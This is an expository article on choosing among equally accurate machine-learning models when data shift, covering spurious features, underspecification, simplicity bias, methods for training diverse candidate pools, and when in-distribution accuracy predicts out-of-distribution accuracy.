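# Choosing among models that rely on different features when the data will change

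## Why equal validation accuracy can hide different models

Model selection is the step in machine learning where a developer picks one of several trained models, called candidates, to put into use. The candidates may differ in design, in training settings, or only in the random seed, a number that fixes chance events in training such as the order of the examples. Developers usually choose by validation accuracy, which is the share of labelled examples held out from training that a candidate labels correctly.

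Validation examples normally come from the same distribution as the training data, so they are in-distribution (ID). Data from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. High validation accuracy is good evidence that a model will do well on ID data, but whether the model also does well on shifted data depends on which features it relies on.

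A feature is any property of an input, such as the shape of an animal in a photograph or the grass behind it. Feature reliance is how much a model's predictions depend on a given feature. One way to measure it is to shuffle the feature across examples, which breaks its link to the label, and see how far accuracy falls. A core feature stays predictive because it is part of the intended task. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the task. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) point out in *Predicting is not Understanding* that a bird classifier should use shape and ignore the background, whereas for traffic signs it makes sense to prioritise colour or texture.

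### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has to tell water birds from land birds, with equal numbers of each. The bird's shape, as far as a network can read it from the picture, is the core feature and agrees with the label in 90% of the training photographs. The background, water or land, is a spurious feature and agrees with the label in 95% of them. One candidate model uses only shape, and the other uses only the background. The chosen model is then used at a zoo, where shape still agrees with the label in 90% of photographs, but the background is unrelated to the type of bird and agrees only half the time.

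Each candidate's accuracy is the rate at which its feature agrees with the label. In the table's second case, shape and background both agree with the label 95% of the time in training.

| Case | Candidate | Validation accuracy (ID) | Accuracy at the zoo (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 90%, background 95% | Shape model | 90% | 90% |
| Shape 90%, background 95% | Background model | 95% | 50% |
| Both 95% | Shape model | 95% | 95% |
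| Both 95% | Background model | 95% | 50% |

In the first case, a developer who chooses by validation accuracy picks the background model, which scores 5 points higher than the shape model on the validation set but 40 points lower at the zoo. Further analysis of the validation set would not correct this choice. If the two features err independently, the models disagree on 14% of the validation photographs, with the background model right on 9.5% of the full set and the shape model on 4.5%. Even the best possible in-distribution classifier with access to both features would predict the label indicated by the background whenever the two conflict.

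When both features are 95% accurate, the two candidate models disagree on 9.5% of the photographs, and on average each is right about half of those. With 1,000 validation photographs, one model will usually lead by a little under a percentage point, purely by chance. A developer who picks the model with the higher score therefore has an even chance of choosing the one whose accuracy drops to 50% when the data changes.

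### Why more of the same data does not settle it

A larger validation set gives a more precise estimate of each model's accuracy on the training distribution, whether the two accuracies are 90% and 95% or both 95%. It can't be used to estimate how often the background will match the bird at the zoo, because the training distribution doesn't determine that.

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, use a similar example. If bird shapes and blue skies predict the label "bird" equally well, the same photographs could just as well belong to a task in which the labels refer to the sky. If two developers have identical data, but one wants a bird detector and the other a sky detector, any selection rule that uses only in-distribution data must give them the same model, which will be wrong for one of them. Even with infinite training data, a model can reach maximum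 in-distribution accuracy while basing every prediction on the sky.

Choosing between such candidates therefore requires either labelled data from somewhere else or knowledge of what the labels are supposed to mean. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad conclude that ID accuracy cannot be used for OOD selection without additional assumptions. One such assumption is that ID and OOD accuracy rise together for the candidates and the shift in question. This may well be true in a given case, but the ID data cannot confirm it.

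### Underspecification in trained networks

The second case in the table is called underspecification, a term from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) later published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They call the full procedure of training and validating a model a pipeline, and a pipeline is underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong held-out performance. These models have equal ID accuracy but behave differently OOD. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch between the training data and the place of use. The first case in the table is a structural mismatch because the model that is best ID is bad for the zoo. In the second case, the developer could have had a good model without losing ID accuracy, but whether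 they got it depended on chance.

The best-known experiment in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) used fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on the photograph collection ImageNet and differing only in their random seeds. The paper's 2020 version reports an accuracy of 75.9% for the fifty on the ordinary validation images, with a spread of 0.11 points. The researchers then tested all fifty on ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as pixelation and motion blur to the test images. On some corruptions, performance varied by orders of magnitude more than on the clean images. A model's rank on one corruption also did not reliably predict its rank on another.

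That experiment does not show which features the fifty networks used, but others in the same study examine feature reliance more directly. Among equally accurate language models built on BERT, a network pretrained on text, the correlation between predictions and gender ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the seed. Models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records differed in how much they relied on the patient's physiology versus operational signals, which are patterns in the record that come from hospital routine.

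A more recent and more extreme example comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted one pretrained recogniser six times on 460 hours of clean read speech from the LibriSpeech corpus, again changing only the seed. The six models differed by 0.04 points of word error rate on held-out LibriSpeech and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, another speech corpus. The model with the best LibriSpeech score did worst on Common Voice. With a gap of 0.04 points and only six runs, that reversal may be an accident, but a developer who followed the usual rule of choosing the best validation score would still have deployed the model that did worst on Common Voice.

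In the same experiment, increasing the data from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech made the seed-to-seed spread in the fairness results 1.37 times as large. Increasing it to 960 hours, which included more varied recordings, reduced the effect but did not remove it.

### The older idea of a Rashomon set

Long before this, Breiman (2001) observed in *Statistical Modeling* that a class of models often contains many different descriptions of the data with about the same minimum error. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film about conflicting accounts of one event (*Systemizing Multiplicity*, 2025). The Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose error is within some tolerance ε of the lowest. With a tolerance of 5 points, both bird classifiers belong to the set in both cases.

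Breiman suggested combining many good models into an ensemble. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) objects that this may not solve the problem, because many different ensembles may also fit the data equally well. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) distinguish two ways equally accurate models can differ. They may give different predictions for the same input (predictive multiplicity), or differ only in how they arrive at their predictions (procedural multiplicity). The paper cites two credit-scoring models that agree on every case, so counting disagreements on the available data would not distinguish them, even though explanations attribute one model's predictions to gender and the other's to income and tax payments.

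Rashomon sets are defined by ID error, not error on shifted data, which is their main difference from underspecification. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) does prove a guarantee for small shifts. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions, a measure of how far apart they are, is at most ε²/8, then every model within ε/2 of the best before the shift stays within ε of the best after it. For a tolerance of 5 points, the permitted divergence is about 0.0003, which in the bird example would let the background's agreement with the label fall from 95% to about 94.4%. The move to the zoo has a divergence of about 0.49, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

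### Simplicity bias

Training is usually more likely to produce one of the two candidates than the other, because networks tend to use the easiest predictive feature. This tendency is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. For telling white swans from bears, colour needs roughly one straight piece but fails on polar bears, while shape needs a more complicated boundary but rarely fails.

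In an image test, Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST to a photograph of a car or truck from CIFAR-10. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to predict the label. Four standard network designs all reached 100% accuracy. Randomising the photographs left their predictions unchanged, but randomising the digits reduced accuracy to chance. The photographs were also learnable, since a network that could use only the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy.

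In a second test, on synthetic data, the simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time, while each of several complex features predicted it 100% of the time. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100% accuracy. Networks trained with the simple feature included scored about 95% on test data, and fell to 50% when Shah and colleagues randomised that feature. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this. Ordinary validation would have favoured a network that used the complex features by 5 points, but training never produced one.

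These data sets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues conjecture that their findings extend to real tasks. Later results are mixed. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern on images where texture matters most. Networks learned from a few low-frequency components, although the many high-frequency ones predicted better. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisited the digit-and-photograph test and found that networks generally do use the photograph, if the top ranks of their spectrum are taken as the most important features. Networks therefore probably don't have to ignore the harder half completely.

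Simplicity bias also explains when additional training data can change the candidates themselves. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as a compressor that settles on the model *p* with the lowest total cost

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where *L(p)* is the number of bits it takes to describe the model, *N* the number of training examples, and *D(p)* the average number of extra bits per label that the model's imperfect predictions cost. A complex model based on the core feature beats a simple spurious one when

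$$N > \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{spurious}}}{D_{\text{spurious}} - D_{\text{core}}}.$$

The switch happens only if the core feature is the better predictor. If it predicts only as well as the spurious feature, or worse, as in the two bird cases, no amount of data will cause the switch.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured handwritten digits with small watermarks added. The amounts of data at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976 with the theory's predictions. The experiments also showed that more data can make networks rely less on the digit's shape. Reliance on shape peaked at an intermediate amount of data, then the networks switched to the watermarks, which were hard to learn but very predictive within the training environments. The theory assumes candidate models use entirely separate features, so switches should be less clear-cut on real tasks, where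 features blend.

### Where the outside information can come from

A developer can use the missing information during training or later, when choosing among trained models. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues argue for using it later, because methods that use it in training need an extra annotation on every training example, such as the environment it came from, while selection may need only a small labelled set.

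Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad list several options for that later stage. The simplest is to choose a model using an OOD validation set, which is labelled data from outside the training distribution, kept separate from the final test data. For the bird classifier, this could be a batch of labelled zoo photographs. Subject experts can instead inspect the candidates with interpretability methods, which are tools for finding out what a model's predictions depend on, and reject any that rely on the water. Task-specific heuristics automate part of this work. For example, a developer who knows that the background should not matter can swap backgrounds and discard any candidate whose answers change. Finally, people can provide extra annotations, either as records of where they look (human attention) or by marking the parts of an input that justify the correct label (rationales).

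## Producing candidates and checking that they differ

A selection method can only find a good model if the pool of candidates contains one. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) show how much this matters on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They altered the training set so that the background always matched the type of bird, then measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of bird and background where a model does worst. Using a few labelled target photographs to pick the better of two independently trained networks gave 36.0%, while picking in the same way between two classifiers trained to differ gave 82.4%.

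### Why new seeds often give near-copies

The easiest way to build a pool of candidates is to train the same network several times with different random seeds, but simplicity bias may lead every run to rely on the same easy feature. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney and colleagues trained 32 networks with different seeds on images made of four tiles, each sufficient to predict the label. All 32 relied on the tile with a handwritten digit. When only one of the other tiles carried the label, their accuracy was about 50%, which is chance. Dropout, which randomly blanks parts of the input during training, raised this to at most about 55%.

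*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, favours a shortcut in a simple setting where the intended label depends on whether two inputs differ. If the training procedure causes this preference, retraining from a new starting point is unlikely to remove it.

Changing the random seed sometimes produces meaningfully different models, as with the fifty ImageNet networks and the six speech recognisers described earlier. Training a few models with different seeds and checking whether they differ is therefore worth doing before trying a more elaborate method.

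### Penalising models that respond to the same inputs

Teney and colleagues instead train all the models together and add a penalty when two of them respond to the same parts of the input. They measure this with input gradients. A model's input gradient is a list of numbers, one per part of the input, giving how fast the model's output changes when that part changes slightly. For models *i* and *j*, the penalty at an input *h* is the dot product of their gradients:

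$$\delta_{ij}(h) = \nabla_h g_i(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_j(h).$$

Here *g<sub>i</sub>(h)* is the score that model *i* gives its top class. The input *h* can be the raw image or a set of features that a shared, pretrained network has extracted from it. The full training objective is

$$\min \; \sum_i R_i + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_k \delta_{ij}(h_k).$$

The first term keeps every model accurate, where *R<sub>i</sub>* is model *i*'s classification loss on the training data. The second sums the penalty over all pairs of models and all training examples *k*, weighted by *λ*.

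The penalty applies only at training points, but it affects predictions elsewhere. All the models fit the training labels, so their outputs are nearly the same at those points. Close to a training point, a model's output changes by roughly its gradient times the distance moved. Models with different gradients therefore diverge further as inputs move away from the training data.

Training the models one after another failed because each new model used another pixel of the same handwritten digit and never moved to a different tile. Training them in parallel, with a penalty on every pair, produced models that used all four tiles.

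### Independence and natural variation

The dot product is an imperfect measure of overlap, because it also falls when a gradient merely gets smaller. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues replaced it with the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}} = \cos^2(\nabla_x f_i, \nabla_x f_j) = \frac{(\nabla_x f_i \cdot \nabla_x f_j)^2}{\|\nabla_x f_i\|^2 \, \|\nabla_x f_j\|^2}.$$

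The squared cosine is 0 when the gradients are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line, whatever their size. For an image with two pixels and gradients (1, 0) and (1, 1), the dot product is 1 and the squared cosine is 0.5. Shrinking the second gradient to (0.1, 0.1) reduces the dot product to 0.1 but leaves the squared cosine at 0.5.

The formula comes from defining two models as locally independent at *x* if their outputs are statistically independent when small random noise changes the input. For very small noise, the mutual information between the outputs, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, is −½ ln(1 − cos²). It is zero exactly when the gradients are at right angles.

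This constraint has a loophole. Most directions in pixel space lead to images that no camera would produce. Two models can have perpendicular gradients that differ only in those directions, and still give identical predictions on every natural image. The second loss closes the loophole by using the data manifold, which is the small part of the input space that natural images occupy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{manifold}} = \| \text{proj}_{\mathcal{M}}(x, \nabla_x f) - \nabla_x f \|^2.$$

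The function proj keeps the part of the gradient that runs along the manifold, so the loss measures how much of the gradient points away from it. Learning the manifold requires unlabelled examples, ideally of the kind expected in use. Teney and colleagues fitted either a principal component analysis, which describes the data with a few straight directions, or a variational autoencoder, a network that can also capture curved structure.

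The total objective is the average classification loss plus weighted averages of these two losses. After training, an optional fine-tuning step removes the two added losses and trains each model further on masked images. Each model's mask keeps only the pixels where that model had the largest gradient of any in the pool. A last optional step merges the masks of the best models and trains a single new model on the pixels the merged mask keeps, which requires a way to choose the best models first.

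### The four-tile experiment

Both methods were tested on these tiled images, called collages. Each collage combines an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 vehicle, as in the earlier pairs, with a 0 or 1 from the house-number collection SVHN and a pullover or coat from Fashion-MNIST. In training, all four tiles match the label. In each of the four test sets, only one tile matches the label and the other three are random.

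The table gives accuracy in the 2022 experiments. The upper bounds come from training on data where only the relevant tile predicts the label. For the pools, each column reports the best model on that test set, so the four numbers in a row can come from four different models.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.8% | 50.0% | about 50% | 50.0% |
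| Dot-product penalty, 128 models | 98.7% | 84.9% | 71.6% | 61.5% |
| Both 2022 losses, 8 models | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% |
| Both 2022 losses, 8 models, fine-tuned | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| Upper bound | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

Eight fine-tuned models come within about 1.5 points of the upper bound on every tile and slightly exceed it on the Fashion-MNIST tile. Much of the gain on that tile comes from fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the 128 models with the older penalty did better there.

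The manifold loss mainly helps keep the pool small. With the squared-cosine loss alone, 1,024 models averaged 71.9% over the four test sets, while eight models trained with both losses averaged 76.2% before fine-tuning. The collages suit these methods, though, because each feature has its own fixed place in the image, whereas shape and colour share the same pixels in a photograph of a bird.

### Training models to disagree on unlabelled data

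Another approach compares the models' predictions instead of their gradients. It requires unlabelled data from outside the training distribution, such as zoo photographs. The models must fit the training labels but give different answers on the new data.

DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, trains one network with several output layers, called heads, on top of shared features. Its objective is

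$$\sum_i R_i + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I_{ij} + \lambda_2 \sum_i B_i.$$

The first term, *R<sub>i</sub>*, is each head's ordinary classification loss on the labelled data. The second, *I<sub>ij</sub>*, is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which is zero when knowing one head's prediction doesn't help predict the other's. The third, *B<sub>i</sub>*, keeps each head's mix of predicted labels close to an expected mix, so that a head can't make the second term zero by giving every image the same label.

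Lee and colleagues use mutual information rather than plain disagreement because two heads can disagree completely and still rely on the same feature. This happens when one head always gives the opposite answer to the other.

D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, does reward plain disagreement. It trains a first model normally, then trains a second with an extra penalty on each unlabelled input:

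$$A = -\log\left(p_1^{(0)} p_2^{(1)} + p_1^{(1)} p_2^{(0)}\right).$$

Here *p*<sub>1</sub><sup>(0)</sup> is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and so on. The sum inside the logarithm is the probability that the two models choose different classes if each draws its answer independently. If the first model gives class 1 a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 1.7 when the second model also gives it 0.9, and about 0.2 when the second model gives it 0.1.

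Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case. If colour and shape predict the label equally well and the first model uses only colour, the second will use only shape, as long as the unlabelled data contain combinations of colour and shape that are missing from the training data.

Both methods therefore depend heavily on the choice of unlabelled data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied how often the spurious feature agreed with the correct label in that data. DivDis did best at 50% agreement and D-BAT at 0%, and accuracy fell by up to 30 points at other values. The best values differ because DivDis rewards models that are statistically independent, while D-BAT rewards models that disagree on every input. In the zoo example, the background agrees with the label half the time, so a shape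 model and a background model are independent but disagree on only half the photographs.

If the spurious feature also agrees with the label throughout the unlabelled data, neither method can separate the two. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a related limit for invariant learning, which looks for features whose link to the label is stable across several training environments. If the spurious correlation is the same in every environment, the stable features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data.

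The choice of architecture and pretraining also matters. Benoit and colleagues found gaps of 10 to 20 points between the best and second-best choice, and the best choice depended on the unlabelled data. With one unlabelled set, D-BAT reached 89.2% with a simple fully connected network and 56.7% with a ResNet-18. With another unlabelled set and the same training data, it reached 55.4% with the fully connected network and 77.0% with the ResNet-18. A pool that mixes architectures is therefore safer than one that varies only the heads of a single network.

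*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) describes a version of disagreement training that does not need a separate OOD set, so it can be used when no suitable unlabelled data exist.

### Results on medical images and visual questions

Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images, and the task is to tell tumours from normal tissue at a hospital that supplied no training data. Teney and colleagues took a network already trained on the task, froze its features and trained 12 new classifiers on top. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), gave 68.4% on the test hospital. The best classifier reached 74.6% with the independence loss, 81.6% with the manifold constraint added, and 82.5% after fine-tuning and merging.

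These figures assume oracle selection, which means choosing the model by its score on the test distribution. They show that the pool contained a good model, but a developer without labels from the unseen hospital might not have found it, especially since the best model for one unseen hospital was typically not the best for another.

The 14-point gain is also larger than usual. When Teney and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten pretrained networks that differed only in their seeds, the gains ranged from 0.9 to 15.1 points and averaged 6.8. Standard training alone scored between 60.2% and 78.5% across the ten networks, so changing the seed could make as much difference as using the method. The worst network reached only 63.7% even after diversification. Its features may have lacked the necessary information, a risk that Pagliardini and colleagues point out for any method that relies on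 a frozen feature extractor.

The disagreement methods have higher reported scores on the same test hospital. DivDis reached 90.4%, using labels from the target hospital to choose between its heads. D-BAT reached 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital and 88.8% with unlabelled images from a different one. However, D-BAT's own baseline was 80.3%, so these numbers don't show how the methods would rank with the same baseline.

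GQA is a collection of questions about photographs. On its yes/no questions, a pool of three models trained with both 2022 losses raised the best accuracy on rare answers from 66.5% to 72.5%, again with oracle selection. The gain on the ordinary validation questions was only 0.8 points. When Teney and colleagues used all question types, accuracy on rare answers fell slightly.

Oracle selection can also favor a lucky model, because the best of 64 test scores tends to be high by chance. Teney and colleagues checked for this by choosing models on PACS, a benchmark of photographs, cartoons, sketches and paintings, and testing them on another collection, VLCS. The model from the diverse pool scored 79.7 on VLCS, on a scale where 100 is perfect ranking, against 74.6 for the best of 64 independently trained models. The two had differed by only about one point on PACS, so the diverse pool's advantage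 was not just due to luck in selection.

### Checking that the candidates differ

The simplest check is to run every candidate on the same unlabelled target data and count how often each pair disagrees:

$$d_{ij} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f_i(x_k) \neq f_j(x_k)].$$

The sum counts the inputs on which models *i* and *j* predict different labels, and *n* is the number of inputs. In the first bird case, the shape and background models disagree on 14% of the validation photographs but on 50% of the zoo photographs. An increase like this shows that the two models respond differently to the shift, and measuring it requires no labeled data.

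Frequent disagreement does not prove that two models use different features. On a two-class task, two models that are each right 70% of the time disagree on 42% of inputs if their errors are unrelated. Disagreement near 100% may only mean that one model predicts the opposite of the other. Mutual information helps detect this inversion because it is high for inverted copies and low for independent predictions. Models that rarely disagree may still use different features, as with the two credit-scoring models that agreed on every case.

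Attribution maps give a more direct view by scoring how much each part of an input contributed to the prediction. The correlation between two models' maps measures how similarly they rank those parts by importance. On the GQA yes/no questions, the average rank correlation was 0.68 for three models with different seeds and 0.59 for three trained with both 2022 losses. With the independence loss alone it was 0.57, but the best accuracy on rare answers was only 67.1%, compared with 72.5% for both losses. Lower correlation therefore means more variety but doesn't guarantee better candidates. The maps also can't distinguish models that use different features of the same region, such as the colour and the shape of a bird.

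The most informative check is to measure each candidate's reliance on features by randomising one feature at a time. This requires labels and a way to change the feature without changing the rest of the input. The collage test sets randomise all tiles but one, so that only the remaining tile predicts the label. In the 2021 experiments, the best model on the SVHN tile scored 79.3% when that tile predicted the label, and close to 50% when the MNIST or CIFAR-10 tile did. If accuracy falls in the same pattern for every candidate, the pool contains near-copies.

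### Pool size and meaningless features

Training a larger pool of models can take fairly little compute, because the models can share each batch of data and a frozen feature extractor. Teney and colleagues ran all their experiments on one laptop. A DivDis training step takes about twice as much compute as a normal one. D-BAT takes more because it trains a new network for each candidate. The larger burden often comes after training, since every extra candidate needs testing or inspection and raises the chance that one will score high by luck.

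Adding models to the pool does not always help. On the collages, increasing the 2021 pool from 8 to 96 models raised the average of the best scores from 73.7% to 78.5%, but with the 2022 method, results got worse when the number of models exceeded 24, the estimated number of independent directions in which the collages vary. A pool that is too small can leave core and spurious features mixed in one model, and one that is too large can split a core feature among several. Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful gain from using more than two models with DivDis or D-BAT.

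They also prove that variety alone does not guarantee an accurate model. For a two-class test set of *n* examples, there are always 2*n* − 1 sets of predictions that agree pairwise on at most half the examples while none is more than 50% accurate. For example, if the test set is two photographs of water birds, three models could answer "land, land", "land, water" and "water, land". Each pair disagrees on at least one photograph, but no model gets more than one right.

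Meaningless candidates take a few recognisable forms. Without the manifold loss, models on the collages relied on one or a few isolated pixels. Other candidates may not fit the training data at all, because the penalties are too strong or the pool is too large. Checking ordinary validation accuracy is enough to remove these.

Disagreement training can also create a new shortcut. If the unlabelled images look very different from the training images, the second model can learn to tell the two sources apart. It can then use the same feature as the first model on both, but reverse its answers on the unlabelled images. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that their method fails to produce diverse features when telling the sources apart is the easier task. Such a model would pass ordinary validation and a count of disagreements, so a developer should also randomise the suspected feature and check that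 the second model depends on it less than the first.

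## What can be judged without new labels

ID validation accuracy is the easiest guide for choosing among candidates because developers already have it. The invented example of the bird classifiers showed that the model with the highest ID accuracy can be the wrong choice. The best-known evidence on how often this happens with real data is encouraging.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and measured the accuracy of each on ID and shifted data. The models ranged from nearest neighbours and logistic regression to modern image networks. On many shifts, a plot of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy was nearly a straight line. OOD accuracy was usually lower, but models with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy.

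The line is straightest after a probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx a \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b.$$

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ⁻¹ turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. On this scale, going from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as going from 97.7% to 99.9%. Without the transform, a straight line could fit only over a limited range, because accuracy can't go above 100%.

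The fit is often very close. R² is the share of the variation in (transformed) OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. It was 0.995 across 1,060 models on CIFAR-10.1, a new test set made in imitation of CIFAR-10, and 0.996 across 219 models on ImageNet-V2, a similar imitation of ImageNet. On satellite images from later years (FMoW) it was 0.984. On animal photographs from new camera traps (iWildCam) it was 0.881 for pretrained models and only 0.536 for models trained from scratch. In several of these settings, Miller and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, the training time and the hyperparameters, which moved models along the line but not off it.

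A simple model explains why a line can appear. Suppose two classes have average inputs **μ** and −**μ**, with random noise of size σ around them, and a linear classifier has weights **θ**. The shift rescales the average by α, moves it by β in some direction **Δ** of length 1, and rescales the noise by γ. The classifier's accuracies then satisfy

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma} \cdot \frac{\theta \cdot \Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

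The first term is the same line for every classifier. The second depends on how far the classifier's weights point in the direction of the shift. If that direction is random and the input has many dimensions, the weights are almost certainly nearly perpendicular to it, and the second term is close to zero. With α/γ = 0.7, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy then gets about 81.5% OOD, and one with 95% gets about 87.5%.

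The derivation assumes that the shift is independent of what the classifiers learned. This assumption fails when the background stops matching the bird, because the shift is then along the direction that a background model uses and a shape model ignores. The second term is large for the background model and near zero for the shape model, so the two models no longer fall on the same line.

### Shifts that break the line

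Miller and colleagues themselves found exceptions. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, models with 95% ID accuracy had accuracies from about 50% to 95% at the unseen hospital. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation, and strong data augmentation narrowed the range but did not eliminate it. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor fit (R² = 0.44). When the noise had the same covariance as the images, meaning it varied across pixels in the same pattern, R² rose to 0.93, as their theory predicts.

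In these exceptions, a developer learns little from ID accuracy, and higher ID accuracy can even go with lower OOD accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this on the same hospital data in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in their pretraining seed, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes over the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher ID accuracy did worse at the unseen hospital. They then used the dot-product penalty described earlier to train more last layers with a wider range of behaviour. In some networks, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

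The experiment also suggests why earlier studies missed the pattern. When Teney and colleagues kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical line and the inverse trend disappeared. Many studies also discard every model below the best ID accuracy before looking at OOD results, which removes the models that could show a trade-off.

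Four of five further datasets had inverse correlations to some extent, this time without the diversity penalty. On Waterbirds and on a collection of research papers that changes over time, the training stage with the best ID accuracy clearly differed from the one with the best OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues do not know how common such cases are. The trade-off is also not inherent in the data, since methods that build in knowledge of the task have beaten both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy that Teney and colleagues obtained on Camelyon17.

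### What the benchmarks leave out

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the line appears because many OOD test sets contain no shift in a spurious correlation that would hurt a model relying on it. By their account, a long list of benchmarks with a tidy line is not evidence that harmful spurious features are rare. If water backgrounds go with water birds in the test set too, a model that relies on the background does well and falls on the line with the other models. The benchmark then measures how well models cope with a new camera or a new year, but it can't be used to tell which of them depend on the background.

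A second paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), finds that the harm can be present in a benchmark without appearing in the average. It introduces a search method called OODSelect, which starts with a table of which models classify which OOD examples correctly. The method then looks for a subset of those examples, of a given size, on which the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is as low as possible. To guard against a chance result, the researchers chose the subset with one group of models and measured the correlation on others.

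The largest effect was on chest X-rays, where the task is to tell whether a scan has any abnormal finding. The models' ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 across all 71,433 scans from an unseen hospital system, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (about 77%). Models with better validation scores therefore tended to do worse on most of the scans, but the remaining scans were enough to reverse the overall trend.

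These subsets varied a lot in size. The largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower covered about half of a collection of online comments, a quarter of the photographs from one camera trap, and only 6% of the sketches in PACS. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so hard or mislabelled examples alone do not explain the effect. The effect changed in strength but persisted when the researchers tested on entirely different families of networks.

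OODSelect deliberately looks for the worst case, which requires labels and hundreds or thousands of models, so a developer can't use it to choose a model for a new site. It does show that a published line for a whole test set doesn't establish that ID accuracy ranks models correctly for each kind of patient or photograph in it.

### When ID accuracy is a reasonable guide

ID accuracy works best when the new data come from nearly the same process as the old, as with ImageNet-V2, and when no known shortcut will change. It is also more useful for large differences in accuracy than for small ones. Miller and colleagues fitted their lines to models of very different quality, from logistic regression to modern networks. Developers usually choose among candidates within a few tenths of a point of each other, for which the line predicts almost the same OOD accuracy. The choice then depends on how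 far each model falls above or below the line, which can't be determined from its ID accuracy.

The candidates should also have had similar training. On iWildCam, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10.2, another test set made to imitate CIFAR-10's, networks trained on ImageNet and used without further training also followed a different line. Two models from different lines can have the same ID accuracy but different expected OOD accuracy.

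ID accuracy is therefore safer for removing clearly weak candidates than for choosing the best one. Even then, a strict cutoff can remove a model worth keeping. In the first bird case, a developer who discards every model more than 2 points below the best loses the shape model, which is 5 points behind.

### What unlabelled target data can add

Inputs are often easier to collect than labels. For example, a zoo can supply thousands of photographs long before anyone has identified the birds in them. Several methods use unlabelled data from the target setting to estimate how accurate a model will be there.

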